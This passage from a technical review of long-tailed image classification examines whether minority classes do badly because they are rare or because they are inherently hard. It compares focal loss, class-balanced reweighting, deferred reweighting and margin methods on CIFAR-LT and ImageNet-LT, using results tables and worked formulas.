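Rarity still seems to have the larger effect. On ImageNet-LT, Kang and colleagues' ordinary network was 58 points less accurate on few-shot classes than on many-shot classes. On balanced ImageNet, the reference network was 34 points less accurate on the hardest third of classes than on the easiest third, even though grouping classes by accuracy makes this gap as large as possible. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in size and ImageNet-LT has far fewer images.

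Hard classes and rare classes also fail in different ways. In a network trained on balanced ImageNet, the last layer's weight vectors were about equally long for all classes, and those of hard classes were at larger angles to the other vectors than those of easy classes. Cui, Zhu and colleagues therefore attribute the low accuracy of hard classes to their more scattered features, not to the last layer.

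The errors also differ in direction. On ImageNet-LT, networks favour the majority classes, whereas on balanced ImageNet they wrongly assign images of many other classes to the hard ones. This fits what Pukowski and Osmani found on balanced CIFAR, where classes with low recall also tended to have low precision (the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it). The correlation was 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100. A class that is only rare should have low recall but fairly high precision, because the network seldom predicts it. Precision could therefore help to tell a hard class from a rare one, though a class can be both.

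### Giving hard classes more images

If some classes are hard even in balanced data, balanced data may not be the best training set. Pukowski and Osmani tested this with hardness-based resampling. They trained ten networks on balanced data and measured each class's hardness by the area under the margin (the margin averaged over all training epochs). They then made each class's share of the training images proportional to its hardness.

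A coefficient $\alpha$ sets how far the class sizes move from balance. Suppose cats and cars start with 5,000 images each, and the rule would give cats 6,000 and cars 4,000. With $\alpha = 1$ the classes get those sizes, and with $\alpha = 3$ they get 8,000 and 2,000. Easy classes lose their easiest images. To add images to hard classes, Pukowski and Osmani compared repeating existing images, using SMOTE, and generating new images with a diffusion model.

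The hardest generated images gave the best results, narrowing the recall gap between easy and hard classes from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 points on CIFAR-100. In another experiment, Pukowski and Osmani removed between a third and three quarters of every class, then used the removed photographs as the new images. The gap fell by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on CIFAR-100, however much they removed.

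Repeated images and SMOTE usually made little difference. Pukowski and Osmani conclude that a hard class needs new, informative images, whereas a rare class can benefit from repeated ones because they restore its influence on training.

The distinction may be less sharp than that. On the reduced version of CIFAR-100, real photographs improved recall about twice as much as repeated or SMOTE images did, so about half of the improvement needed no new photographs. That half may have come from the change in class frequencies, since a network trained on more images of boys will predict "boy" more often. This raises recall for boys but also creates more false positives, and precision gaps did widen in these experiments. But average recall and precision mostly held steady or rose slightly, so the method did more than trade errors on one class for errors on another.

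These results suggest that a class can be hard in that it needs more images than other classes to reach the same recall, and the number of extra images can be very large. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* separated MNIST digits into easy and hard ones, based on which digits networks still misclassified at a particular stage of training. Adding 3,250 easy digits to the training set raised accuracy on easy test digits from 47% to 80%, while adding 5,000 hard digits raised accuracy on hard test digits from 17% to only 24%. There was about one hard digit for every 13 easy ones, but rarity alone doesn't explain why extra hard digits helped so little.

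### Predicting a class's difficulty from something other than its size

Sinha, Ohashi and Nakamura (2020), in *Class-Wise Difficulty-Balanced Loss for Solving Class-Imbalance*, argue that the number of training samples isn't always a good guide to how much weight a class should get. They instead use the class's difficulty, defined as one minus the network's current accuracy on it. This measure may be useful for steering training, but it can't explain why a class has low accuracy, because it only restates that accuracy.

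Wei, Ouyang and Ye (2025) warn in *Divide, Weight, and Route* against conflating rarity with difficulty. They plot accuracy against class size on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100 and describe the correlation as weak, with some rare classes learned well and some fairly common ones learned badly. Such exceptions surely exist, but their own baseline scores 66.1% on many-shot classes, 37.3% on medium-shot and 10.6% on few-shot, so class size must predict accuracy quite well overall.

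Measures based on the geometry of the data avoid this circularity, at least in principle. *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* (2022) measures a class by its semantic scale, which is the volume that its samples or features span. The idea is that a class with more varied members takes up more space. Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs*, define the volume of a class's features as

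$$\text{Vol} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \det(I + \Sigma)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much they vary in each direction, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the features vary in two directions with a variance of 3 in each, the determinant is 4 × 4 = 16 and the volume is 2. If they vary in only one of those directions, the volume is 1.

This measure also depends partly on class size. A class of five images can vary in at most four directions, however diverse the class really is. In an imbalanced training set, a small class may have a small measured volume just because it has few images.

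Ma and colleagues found that curvature is a better predictor of a class's accuracy. They treated the features of a class as points on a curved surface in many dimensions. Around each point they fitted a quadratic surface to the 40 nearest neighbours and calculated how sharply it bends, then averaged the results over the class. They trained 13 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and found that classes with more strongly curved features had lower accuracy. The pattern held for all 13 networks on CIFAR-100, which has enough classes (100) to make a coincidence unlikely. They treated all three datasets as balanced, although SVHN's standard training set has about three times as many 1s as 9s.

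Ma and colleagues found that as training went on, accuracy correlated less strongly with how far a class stands apart from the others and more strongly with curvature. Curvature reliably predicted accuracy only in the last hidden layer, not a third or two thirds of the way through the network. It therefore describes how the network represents a class more than it describes the photographs. A class could have strongly curved features because the network learned it badly, in which case curvature would be another symptom of difficulty and not its source.

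### Overlap and small clusters

The same question came up earlier with other kinds of classifier. Japkowicz, in *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets*, showed experimentally that class imbalance hinders neural networks. Other researchers then varied imbalance and class overlap together on artificial data. *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* (2022) reviews these studies and reports a common finding that imbalance alone cannot account for the loss of performance, because overlap also matters. It adds that several of the studies tested only one classifier or a few similar ones, on quite different kinds of data, so their results may not apply to other classifiers.

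In *Overlap versus Imbalance*, Denil and Trappenberg distinguish more sharply between the two problems. They regard imbalance as a symptom of small disjuncts, or small isolated clusters within a class, which larger training sets solve. More training data doesn't solve overlap between classes, and can even make it worse. On this account, a minority class of trucks is hard because the training set has too few trucks, while "screen" and "monitor" would stay hard to tell apart with a million photographs of each.

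The effects of small clusters and class rarity are difficult to separate in practice. Weiss, in *Research on Small Disjuncts*, found that small clusters have higher error rates than large ones partly because a disproportionate number of them belong to minority classes, whose predictions are wrong more often anyway. Small clusters may still explain some of the minority classes' errors.

### Making a class rare and changing nothing else

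The cleanest way to study rarity is to take two equally difficult classes and remove samples from one. Ghosh, Bellinger and colleagues (2021) did this with artificial data in *On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity*. Each sample is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into equal intervals that alternate between the two classes. The simplest version has two intervals and the most complex has 32. The classes are mirror images, so neither is harder to learn. Ghosh and colleagues then reduced one class to as little as a sixteenth of its size and left the other unchanged.

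They did this with a small dataset of about 310 samples and a large one of 5,000 (both before thinning). The same imbalance ratio of 16 leaves very different amounts of data in each minority stretch:

| Stretches | Minority samples per stretch, small dataset | Minority samples per stretch, large dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 156 |
| 4 | 5 | 78 |
| 8 | 2 | 39 |
| 16 | 1 | 20 |
| 32 | 0.6 | 10 |

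Networks were scored by the geometric mean of the two recalls, which is 0 if the network misses one class entirely. On the small dataset with two stretches, a network with three hidden layers scored 1 when the classes were balanced and 0.7 to 0.8 at the two strongest imbalances. With four stretches, it scored 0 at those same two imbalances. On the large dataset, a network with five hidden layers classified both two and four stretches perfectly at every imbalance ratio. The damage from a ratio of 16 therefore ranged from none to missing one class entirely, depending on the setting.

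Complexity also hurt performance on its own. With 16 or 32 stretches, even the five-layer network did badly, and imbalance made its results worse. Ghosh and colleagues also tested two overlapping clouds of points in five dimensions. When the overlap was heavy, scores were poor and fell further as the minority class shrank, and extra layers didn't help. Rarity and difficulty seem to compound each other, and the number of samples for each distinct part of a class matters more than the ratio between the classes.

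Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, ran a similar test on photographs. They used pictures of 1,000 bird species from eBird, to which birdwatchers upload their sightings, and a network pretrained on ImageNet. They made 10 or 100 species the majority and varied the number of images in the majority and minority classes separately. They also measured minority accuracy with the majority species struck out as possible answers:

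| Majority species | Images per majority species | Images per minority species | Minority accuracy | Minority accuracy, majority species struck out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 33.4% | 34.2% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 38.6% | 50.9% |

Cutting the minority bird species from 100 images to 10 more than halved their accuracy, although the species were the same and the majority species kept their 100 images. Raising the majority species from 100 images to 10,000 increased the imbalance ratio from 10 to 1,000 but did not lower accuracy. The minority species lost accuracy because they had few images, not because they were outnumbered.

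Van Horn and Perona's conclusion that extra majority images do little or nothing for the minority seems too strong, judging by the last column. When the 100 majority species were struck out as possible answers, raising their images from 10 to 1,000 per species increased minority accuracy from 35.0% to 50.9%, so the extra images did improve the features. Most of this improvement disappeared when the network could also answer with a majority species, because it then assigned many minority birds to those species. Striking out 100 species makes the task slightly easier, but this added only 1 point when all species had 10 images. The other 11 points or so of the gap in the last row look like the effect of the misplaced boundary that the prior account predicts.

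Larger majority classes did lower minority accuracy in Fang and colleagues' experiments, but three to seven of the ten classes were majority classes. In Van Horn and Perona's experiments, at most a tenth of the species were majority classes, and the network had already learned good general features from ImageNet. Imbalance probably lowers minority accuracy more when majority classes make up a large share of the classes.

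### A correlation of −0.94 and its confound

Shinde and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50 and recorded the average entropy of the network's predictions for each class at epoch 75. Classes with higher entropy tended to have lower final test accuracy. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders, was −0.94. A perfectly reversed order would give −1, and swapping five separate pairs of neighbours in that order would give −0.94 for ten classes.

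They note that airplanes and cars had low entropy and high accuracy, while dogs and horses had high entropy and low accuracy, "independent of their position in the long-tailed distribution". They take this to confirm that entropy reflects the difficulty of the class itself, not just its number of samples.

Whether that follows depends on which classes were large. Shinde and colleagues don't describe how they assigned sizes to classes. The usual rule for CIFAR-10-LT, given earlier, makes a class smaller the higher its index number, and CIFAR-10 numbers its classes in a fixed order that starts with airplane and car. At a ratio of 50, the rule gives these sizes:

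| Class | Training images | How Shinde and colleagues describe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 5,000 | easy |
| Car | 3,237 | easy |
| Bird | 2,096 | |
| Cat | 1,357 | |
| Deer | 878 | |
| Dog | 568 | hard |
| Frog | 368 | |
| Horse | 238 | hard |
| Ship | 154 | |
| Truck | 100 | |

If the paper used this rule, its two easy classes are the two largest, and its hard classes have 568 and 238 images. It probably did, since it compares its scores directly with published results on the same benchmark and describes its protocols as standard. In that case, the four examples fit the opposite conclusion just as well. If entropy rose and accuracy fell steadily as classes got smaller, and nothing else mattered, the correlation would be −1.

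Entropy at epoch 75 of a 200-epoch run probably also depends on class size, because networks learn majority classes first. If a network has barely started to learn a class, its predictions for that class will be uncertain whether or not the class is hard.

Even if class sizes were assigned at random, the correlation would not be enough to support the argument. It shows that entropy predicts accuracy, but showing that entropy is independent of size requires comparing entropy with size, and Shinde and colleagues don't report that comparison. Ship and truck, the two smallest classes under the usual rule, would be the most informative. If both had higher accuracy than dogs and horses, something other than size would have to explain it, but the discussion doesn't mention either class.

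The classes of CIFAR-10 do differ in difficulty, as Pukowski and Osmani's result for cats shows. But a benchmark that always makes airplanes common and trucks rare can't separate the effect of a class's size on its accuracy from the effect of its difficulty.

### An experiment that would separate them

The obvious remedy is to change which classes are rare. One would train a set of networks on CIFAR-10-LT and give the ten sizes to the classes in a different order each time. Ten orders are enough for every class to take every size once. The accuracy $a_{c,s}$ of class $c$ when it has size $s$ then splits into parts:

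$$a_{c,s} = \mu + u_c + v_s + e_{c,s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_c$ is the part that depends only on the class, and $v_s$ is the part that depends only on its size. If rarity explained everything, every $u_c$ would be close to zero, and if inherent difficulty explained everything, every $v_s$ would be. The remainder $e_{c,s}$ would show whether hard classes lose more accuracy than easy ones when they become rare, as Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest.

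Training a separate network on balanced data would give a measure of hardness that class size can't influence. If that measure predicted $u_c$, hardness would be a property of the class that carries over to imbalanced training. Low confidence in the imbalanced network can't show whether it does, because it mixes $u_c$ with $v_s$.

The orders would also need to vary the relative sizes of similar classes. Under the usual rule, trucks are the smallest class and cars, which look like them, are the second largest. Accuracy on trucks might be much higher if cars were rare too, but testing a single fixed order wouldn't show that.

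Several studies come close to separating the effect of rarity from the difficulty of the classes themselves. Buda and colleagues drew a new set of minority classes for each of their 50 repeats on MNIST, so their averages don't depend on which digits were rare, but they studied the overall effect of imbalance, not its effect on individual digits. Forouzesh and Thiran's Tiny ImageNet experiment has 40 classes at each size level, which evens out much of the difference in difficulty between levels but doesn't measure it.

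Pukowski and Osmani come closest to measuring hardness separately from rarity, because they measured it in networks trained on balanced data and only then changed the class sizes. But they always gave more images to the harder classes, so size was still linked to hardness, in the opposite direction from what a long-tailed benchmark might produce by accident. Assigning the same sizes to classes at random, with the same measure of hardness, would remove that link.

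## Does treating minority samples as hard samples help?

According to the hard-sample view, a training loss that gives hard samples more weight should restore some of the accuracy that minority classes lose, even if it ignores class sizes. Focal loss weights samples this way, so it can be used to test the view directly. A stricter test corrects for class size first and then checks whether weighting by hardness improves accuracy further.

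### Focal loss against cross-entropy

Cui and colleagues compared several losses on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT with the same 32-layer network. Their focal loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so its natural baseline is sigmoid cross-entropy, which does the same. They tried focusing exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2, and the table gives the lowest of the three errors.

| Test error at imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10-LT, 200 | CIFAR-10-LT, 100 | CIFAR-10-LT, 50 | CIFAR-100-LT, 200 | CIFAR-100-LT, 100 | CIFAR-100-LT, 50 |
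| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 34.32% | 29.64% | 25.19% | 65.16% | 61.68% | 56.15% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 34.51% | 29.55% | 23.84% | 64.39% | 61.22% | 55.85% |
| Focal loss, best exponent | 34.71% | 29.62% | 23.28% | 64.38% | 61.31% | 55.68% |
| Class-balanced loss, best version | 31.11% | 25.43% | 20.73% | 63.77% | 60.40% | 54.68% |

Across all ten settings, including the milder imbalance ratios of 20 and 10, focal loss did worse than sigmoid cross-entropy in five. It never did better by more than 0.6 points, even though picking the best of three exponents favours it.

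The last row is Cui and colleagues' own method, which weights classes by size. They reason that each new image of a class is more likely to repeat what earlier images already showed, so they replace the count $n$ with an "effective number" of images and weight each sample by its inverse:

$$E_n = \frac{1 - \beta^n}{1 - \beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.9999$, the best value on CIFAR-10-LT, 5,000 images count as 3,935 and 50 images as 49.9, so a sample from the smallest class weighs 79 times as much as one from the largest. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, the best value was 0.9, and a sample from the smallest class weighs only 2.4 times as much. Weighting by class size lowered the error by about 4 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 1 point on CIFAR-100-LT.

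These are overall errors, so focal loss might still have shifted accuracy towards the minority classes. In 2021, Duggal, Freitas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT and broke the results down by class size in *HAR*, a later paper on the early-exit method described above. The last row adds deferred reweighting, a schedule from Cao and colleagues that weights classes by size only towards the end of training.

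| Loss | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 63.8% | 38.5% | 13.6% | 44.9% |
| Focal loss, exponent 0.5 | 63.5% | 38.5% | 13.6% | 44.7% |
| Focal loss, exponent 1 | 62.8% | 37.1% | 12.7% | 43.7% |
| Focal loss, exponent 2 | 62.1% | 36.6% | 11.9% | 43.1% |
| Cross-entropy, deferred reweighting | 60.3% | 45.2% | 27.0% | 48.5% |

As the loss focused more strongly on hard samples, accuracy fell in every group, including the few-shot classes that this focus should have helped most. Weighting by class size doubled few-shot accuracy.

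One likely reason is that majority classes also have many hard samples. If the network has low confidence on 5% of a 5,000-image class, that is 250 images, five times the size of a 50-image class. Focal loss keeps the weight of all 250, and any that the network confuses with the minority class will push that class's logit down.

Focal loss did slightly better with a pretrained model. In *TARS*, Park, Kim and Ro (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, to name species of squirrels, damselflies and birds. Compared with cross-entropy, focal loss raised few-shot accuracy by 2.3 points for squirrels, 1.4 for damselflies and 2.5 for birds. The squirrels and damselflies come from iNaturalist 2018, which has three test photographs per species, so each of those gains amounts to one photograph. Class-balanced sampling raised few-shot accuracy by 11.9 points for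 squirrels and 8.1 for birds, and left it unchanged for damselflies.

### Adding hardness to a correction for class size

Hardness could still matter once the classes have equal influence. Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning*, tested focal loss on top of logit adjustment and Balanced Softmax. They also tried a gentler weighting of their own, in which a sample's weight rises as confidence falls. Duggal and colleagues combined deferred reweighting with their early exits, which make hard images accumulate more loss.

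Son, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty-aware Balancing Margin Loss for Long-tailed Recognition*, used margins instead of weights. Their loss sets a wider margin for smaller classes and widens it further for images the network currently misclassifies. The table compares overall accuracy with and without the hardness part, and both versions correct for class size. The CIFAR-100-LT results are at an imbalance ratio of 100.

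| Hardness method | Added to | Benchmark | Without | With | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focal loss | logit adjustment | CIFAR-100-LT | 43.9% | 43.9% | Jagati and colleagues |
| Focal loss | Balanced Softmax | CIFAR-100-LT | 45.0% | 45.1% | Jagati and colleagues |
| Focal loss | deferred reweighting | ImageNet-LT | 48.5% | 47.9% | Duggal and colleagues |
| Early exits | deferred reweighting | ImageNet-LT | 48.5% | 48.9% | Duggal and colleagues |
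| Early exits | deferred reweighting and LDAM | ImageNet-LT | 48.8% | 51.0% | Duggal and colleagues |
| Extra margin for misclassified images | Balanced Softmax and class margins | CIFAR-100-LT | 50.6% | 51.3% | Son and colleagues |
| Confidence weights | Balanced Softmax | CIFAR-100-LT | 45.0% | 48.9% | Jagati and colleagues |

Focal loss added nothing. The other methods all show gains, but the gains are hard to credit to hard minority samples.

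With LDAM, early exits raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT by 2.7 points for many-shot classes, 2.5 for medium-shot classes and 0.1 for few-shot classes. On iNaturalist 2018, few-shot accuracy fell slightly. Duggal and colleagues note that the many-shot classes drive the improvement. The method seems to protect hard majority images from the side effects of weighting by class size.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A Re-Balancing Strategy for Class-Imbalanced Classification Based on Instance Difficulty*, start from the same concern that lowering the weight of a majority class makes its difficult images even harder to learn. They therefore set each image's sampling probability by how slowly the network learns it, and they report that this clearly beats earlier rebalancing methods. Their result is a reason to care about hard samples in all classes, but it does not explain why minority classes do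 badly.

Early exits also add classifiers that send a training signal directly to the early layers, which might help even if no image left early. Duggal and colleagues' ablations don't test this, but they do vary how confident a classifier must be before an image can leave. Raising that threshold from 0.75 to 0.9, which lets fewer images leave early, increased validation accuracy from 48.0% to 50.5%. Raising it further to 0.95 reduced accuracy to 50.0%.

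Son and colleagues' ablation is the cleanest, because it adds one component at a time to an otherwise identical network. The class margin is $0.1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the size of the class relative to the smallest one. It is an angle in radians between an image's features and the weight vector of its class. A misclassified image gets an additional margin of

$$m_I = \frac{0.1}{\rho} \cdot \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}$$

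where $\theta$ is the current angle. For the smallest class, the class margin is 5.7 degrees, and a misclassified image at right angles to its weight vector gets another 2.9. In a class 100 times larger, both are 100 times smaller, so hardness has a noticeable effect only within minority classes.

The extra margin added 0.7 points each to Balanced Softmax and cross-entropy when the class margin was already in place. This gain may be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When Shinde and colleagues trained their own method five times on the same benchmark, the standard deviation was 0.86 points. Still, getting the same gain with both losses suggests a small real effect.

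Confidence weights show the largest gain in the table, 3.9 points. Jagati and colleagues multiply each sample's loss by

$$\Omega = (e - f')^{\,0.75 - p}$$

where $p$ is the confidence and $f'$ is the class's share of the data if $p$ is below 0.75, and one minus that share otherwise. The formula is meant to combine hardness with class size, but no class in CIFAR-100-LT makes up more than 5% of the data. A sample with a confidence near zero gets a weight of 2.12 if it comes from the smallest class and 2.09 if it comes from the largest. The method is therefore close to a pure test of weighting by confidence on top of Balanced Softmax, and by that reading hardness helps a good deal.

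The results don't seem very reliable, though. Combined with logit adjustment, the method scored 45.9% at an imbalance ratio of 200 and 44.7% at 100, so it did better on the harder problem. On ImageNet-LT, the same setting scores 44.1% in the ablation and 45.6% in the main results. The baseline is also weak, since Son and colleagues got 49.4% on the same benchmark from plain Balanced Softmax with stronger data augmentation, which is more than the combined method's 48.9%.

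### Difficulty measured for whole classes

Other methods measure the difficulty of a class instead of an image. Shinde and colleagues add a penalty for each class that grows with the share of predictions the class receives. Classes with high prediction entropy get a smaller penalty. When they removed entropy from the formula, accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 100 fell from 80.2% to 76.2% on CIFAR-10-LT and from 49.8% to 44.8% on CIFAR-100-LT.

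The scores for the full method come from its best runs. Its averages over five runs were 79.8% and 48.9%, so the true contribution of entropy is probably a little smaller. Even without entropy, the penalty corrects for class size, because majority classes receive the most predictions. Shinde and colleagues don't report a version that replaces entropy with class counts. In their list of published results, Balanced Softmax, which uses only class counts, scores 84.9% and 50.8%, both higher than their own best. Differences in training recipe may explain some of that gap.

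Park and colleagues define "tailness" as rarity multiplied by recognition error, and use it in a second stage of training based on reinforcement learning. The model generates eight answers for each image, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it names the right species and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the better answers in the group more likely. TARS multiplies this training signal by a weight for the image's class, based on

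$$t_c = \left( \frac{\bar n}{n_c} \cdot \text{err}_c \right)^{0.75}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training images in the class, $\bar n$ is the average over classes, and $\text{err}_c$ is the model's error on the class's training images after the first stage. They divide $t_c$ by its median over classes and never let the weight drop below 1. If the average class has 100 images, a class with 10 images and an error of 50% has a tailness of 3.3. A class of the same size with an error of 10% has a tailness of 1.

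On the squirrel dataset, TARS reached 48.4% accuracy on few-shot classes, compared with 42.1% for reinforcement learning without the weights. Weighting by the product of rarity and error also beat weighting by rarity alone, error alone or their sum, both on few-shot classes and overall. That is the right comparison for this question, but Park and colleagues made it on a single dataset of 36 species, whose standard test set has 108 photographs.

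Second-stage class-balanced sampling, which uses only class frequency, beat TARS on few-shot classes in all four main datasets, scoring 52.4% on the squirrels. TARS had higher overall accuracy on all four because it lost less accuracy on the larger classes. A method that prioritised difficult images without regard to class size raised few-shot accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the other two. Most of the gain for minority classes therefore seems to come from using frequency, and the error term seems mainly to avoid extra training on rare classes that the model already recognises.

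Another experiment by Park and colleagues may help explain why hardness is an unreliable guide. When they recomputed each class's error after every epoch, which should be more accurate than measuring it once at the start, few-shot accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.8%. They suggest that training error on rare classes drops as training goes on, which lowers those classes' weights even though the model may still do badly on new images of them.

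### Why extra weight loses its effect

Weighting by class size can fail as well. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training but lose their effect as training continues. Cao and colleagues connect this to the behavior of logistic regression described earlier. When the data are separable and nothing limits the size of the model's parameters, long training leads to the boundary with the largest margin, which depends on where the nearest samples are and not on how heavily each one is weighted.

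A one-dimensional example makes the mechanism visible. Suppose the nearest majority sample is at −1 and the nearest minority sample is at 1, and the classifier's score is $a(x - b)$. The boundary is at $b$, and $a$ sets the scale of the logits. Once the classifier gets both samples right by a comfortable margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss of each is close to $e^{-m}$. If the minority sample has weight $w$, the total is

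$$w\, e^{-a(1-b)} + e^{-a(1+b)}$$

which is smallest at $b = -\log w / (2a)$. With a weight of 100 and a scale of 5, the boundary sits at −0.46, nearly halfway from the midpoint to the majority sample. At a scale of 10 it is at −0.23, and at a scale of 50 it is at −0.05. Training keeps lowering the loss by enlarging $a$, so the boundary drifts back to the middle as if the weight were not there.

For a sample with a comfortable margin, $1 - p$ is also close to $e^{-m}$, so focal loss with an exponent of 2 is close to $e^{-3m}$, which is about the cross-entropy the sample would have if its logits were three times as large. In this simple setting, focal loss leads to the same family of boundaries as cross-entropy, which fits the simulation in which Jin and colleagues found no difference between the two. The argument is only suggestive for real networks, because they also learn their features.

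Anything that stops the logits from growing preserves the effect of the loss weights. Weight decay penalises large network weights, and early stopping ends training while $a$ is still moderate. In the example, a classifier whose scale stays at 5 keeps its boundary at −0.46. Cao and colleagues note that they used substantial weight decay in their experiments.

Timing also affects the features the network learns. Cao and colleagues found that weighting or resampling from the start gives worse features than plain training, which they checked by training new linear classifiers on those features with a large balanced dataset. Deferred reweighting avoids this by learning the features without weights. It adds the weights after the learning rate has dropped, when the network no longer changes much, and training ends soon afterwards. Son and colleagues' rerun on CIFAR-100-LT used the weights only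 in the last 40 of 200 epochs. Few-shot accuracy rose from 10.5% to 24.9%, many-shot accuracy fell from 73.0% to 65.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 44.6% to 48.3%.

Changing the margin can also make the correction last, but only if the logits are bounded. Subtracting a constant $\Delta$ from the true class's logit turns the loss of a well-classified sample into $e^{\Delta} e^{-m}$, which is the same as giving the sample a weight of $e^{\Delta}$. A margin of 4.6 is therefore equivalent to a weight of about 100, and its effect would fade in the same way if the logits could grow without limit. LDAM caps the logits by scaling the features and weight vectors, so its margins keep their effect however long training lasts.

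### Matching specialised methods with ordinary settings

More basically, the comparisons between losses may not be fair. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues reran many of the specialised methods, along with plain cross-entropy, with one carefully tuned recipe. The recipe combined small batches, strong data augmentation, label smoothing (training towards slightly less than 100% confidence) and a running average of the network's weights.

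With it, cross-entropy reached 84.9% on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. Focal loss reached 83.2%, LDAM with deferred reweighting 84.9%, and weighting classes by size from the start 81.8%. On CIFAR-100-LT the figures were 47.7%, 47.1%, 47.2% and 42.1%. Focal loss never clearly beat cross-entropy on any of their benchmarks, or on three sets of medical and satellite images. The breakdown by class size on CIFAR-100-LT shows the same pattern:

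| Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 70.5% | 42.3% | 20.1% |
| Focal loss | 69.3% | 39.0% | 19.8% |
| Weighting by class size | 67.1% | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 68.9% | 38.1% | 18.4% |
| LDAM, deferred reweighting | 70.6% | 42.1% | 20.8% |
| Their best combination | 70.4% | 42.3% | 23.9% |

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attribute the benefit of tuning to reduced overfitting. Augmentation improved accuracy much more for minority classes than for majority classes. Small batches helped more as the imbalance grew, even though many of them contained no minority samples. On balanced CIFAR-100, accuracy kept rising with ResNet size, but under strong imbalance it peaked at about 20 million parameters and then declined. This is in tension with Bachoc and colleagues' advice to use larger networks, which they base mostly on how quickly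 larger networks fit the training data.

They also checked that plain cross-entropy eventually fits every training sample, at imbalance ratios up to 10,000, so the differences between methods must come from how well they generalise. Weighting and resampling packed the minority training features more tightly than cross-entropy did and gave lower test accuracy, as one would expect if extra weight on a few images encourages the network to memorise them. But this pattern comes from five methods, and the differences in tightness are not much larger than their error bars.

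Their best combination includes a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss. They describe it as giving minority classes a larger search step to keep the boundary further from minority samples. But the formula in their appendix, $\rho/(1 - p_i)$ for a class with share $p_i$ of the data, gives the larger step to majority classes, so it's unclear which version produced the results.

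Corrections for imbalance can still be useful. The comparison leaves out logit adjustment and Balanced Softmax, the strongest simple corrections in the other studies. Son and colleagues also used strong augmentation, and Balanced Softmax still beat cross-entropy by 4.8 points. In the comparison, tuning removed most of the advantage of the methods tested, though focal loss had little to begin with, and few-shot classes were still 50 points behind many-shot classes.

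### From the remedy back to the cause

These results may be weak evidence about why minority classes fail, because a remedy can work without confirming the explanation that inspired it. Deferred reweighting helps minority classes a great deal, perhaps because the boundary was in the wrong place or because the network had not finished learning the minority. TARS helps when it multiplies rarity by error, but a high error on a rare class could come from a misplaced boundary just as easily as from confusing images. Focal loss helped in object detection, and Lin and colleagues' own measurements suggest that it did so mainly by reducing the weight of easy background regions.

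A remedy's failure is also hard to interpret. Focal loss may have failed on long-tailed benchmarks because minority samples are not especially hard, because its weights shrink once the network fits its training data, or because most of the weight goes to hard majority samples.

Mislabelled images are another possible problem. Cui and colleagues warn that weighting hard samples more heavily also gives more weight to wrong labels. If 1% of the images in CIFAR-10-LT had wrong labels, that would be 124 images, more than twice the size of the smallest class. A well-trained network gives a wrong label low confidence, so focal loss would leave those images at nearly full weight. Focal loss could therefore make things worse even if minority samples are hard in exactly the way the hard-sample explanation describes.

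I think a more important problem is that all of these methods measure hardness on training images. A network that has memorised its 50 training images of trucks classifies them with high confidence, so they count as easy and the loss stops emphasising them, even though the network still misclassifies new trucks. Measuring hardness on held-out images would avoid this, but a class with 50 images has few to spare.
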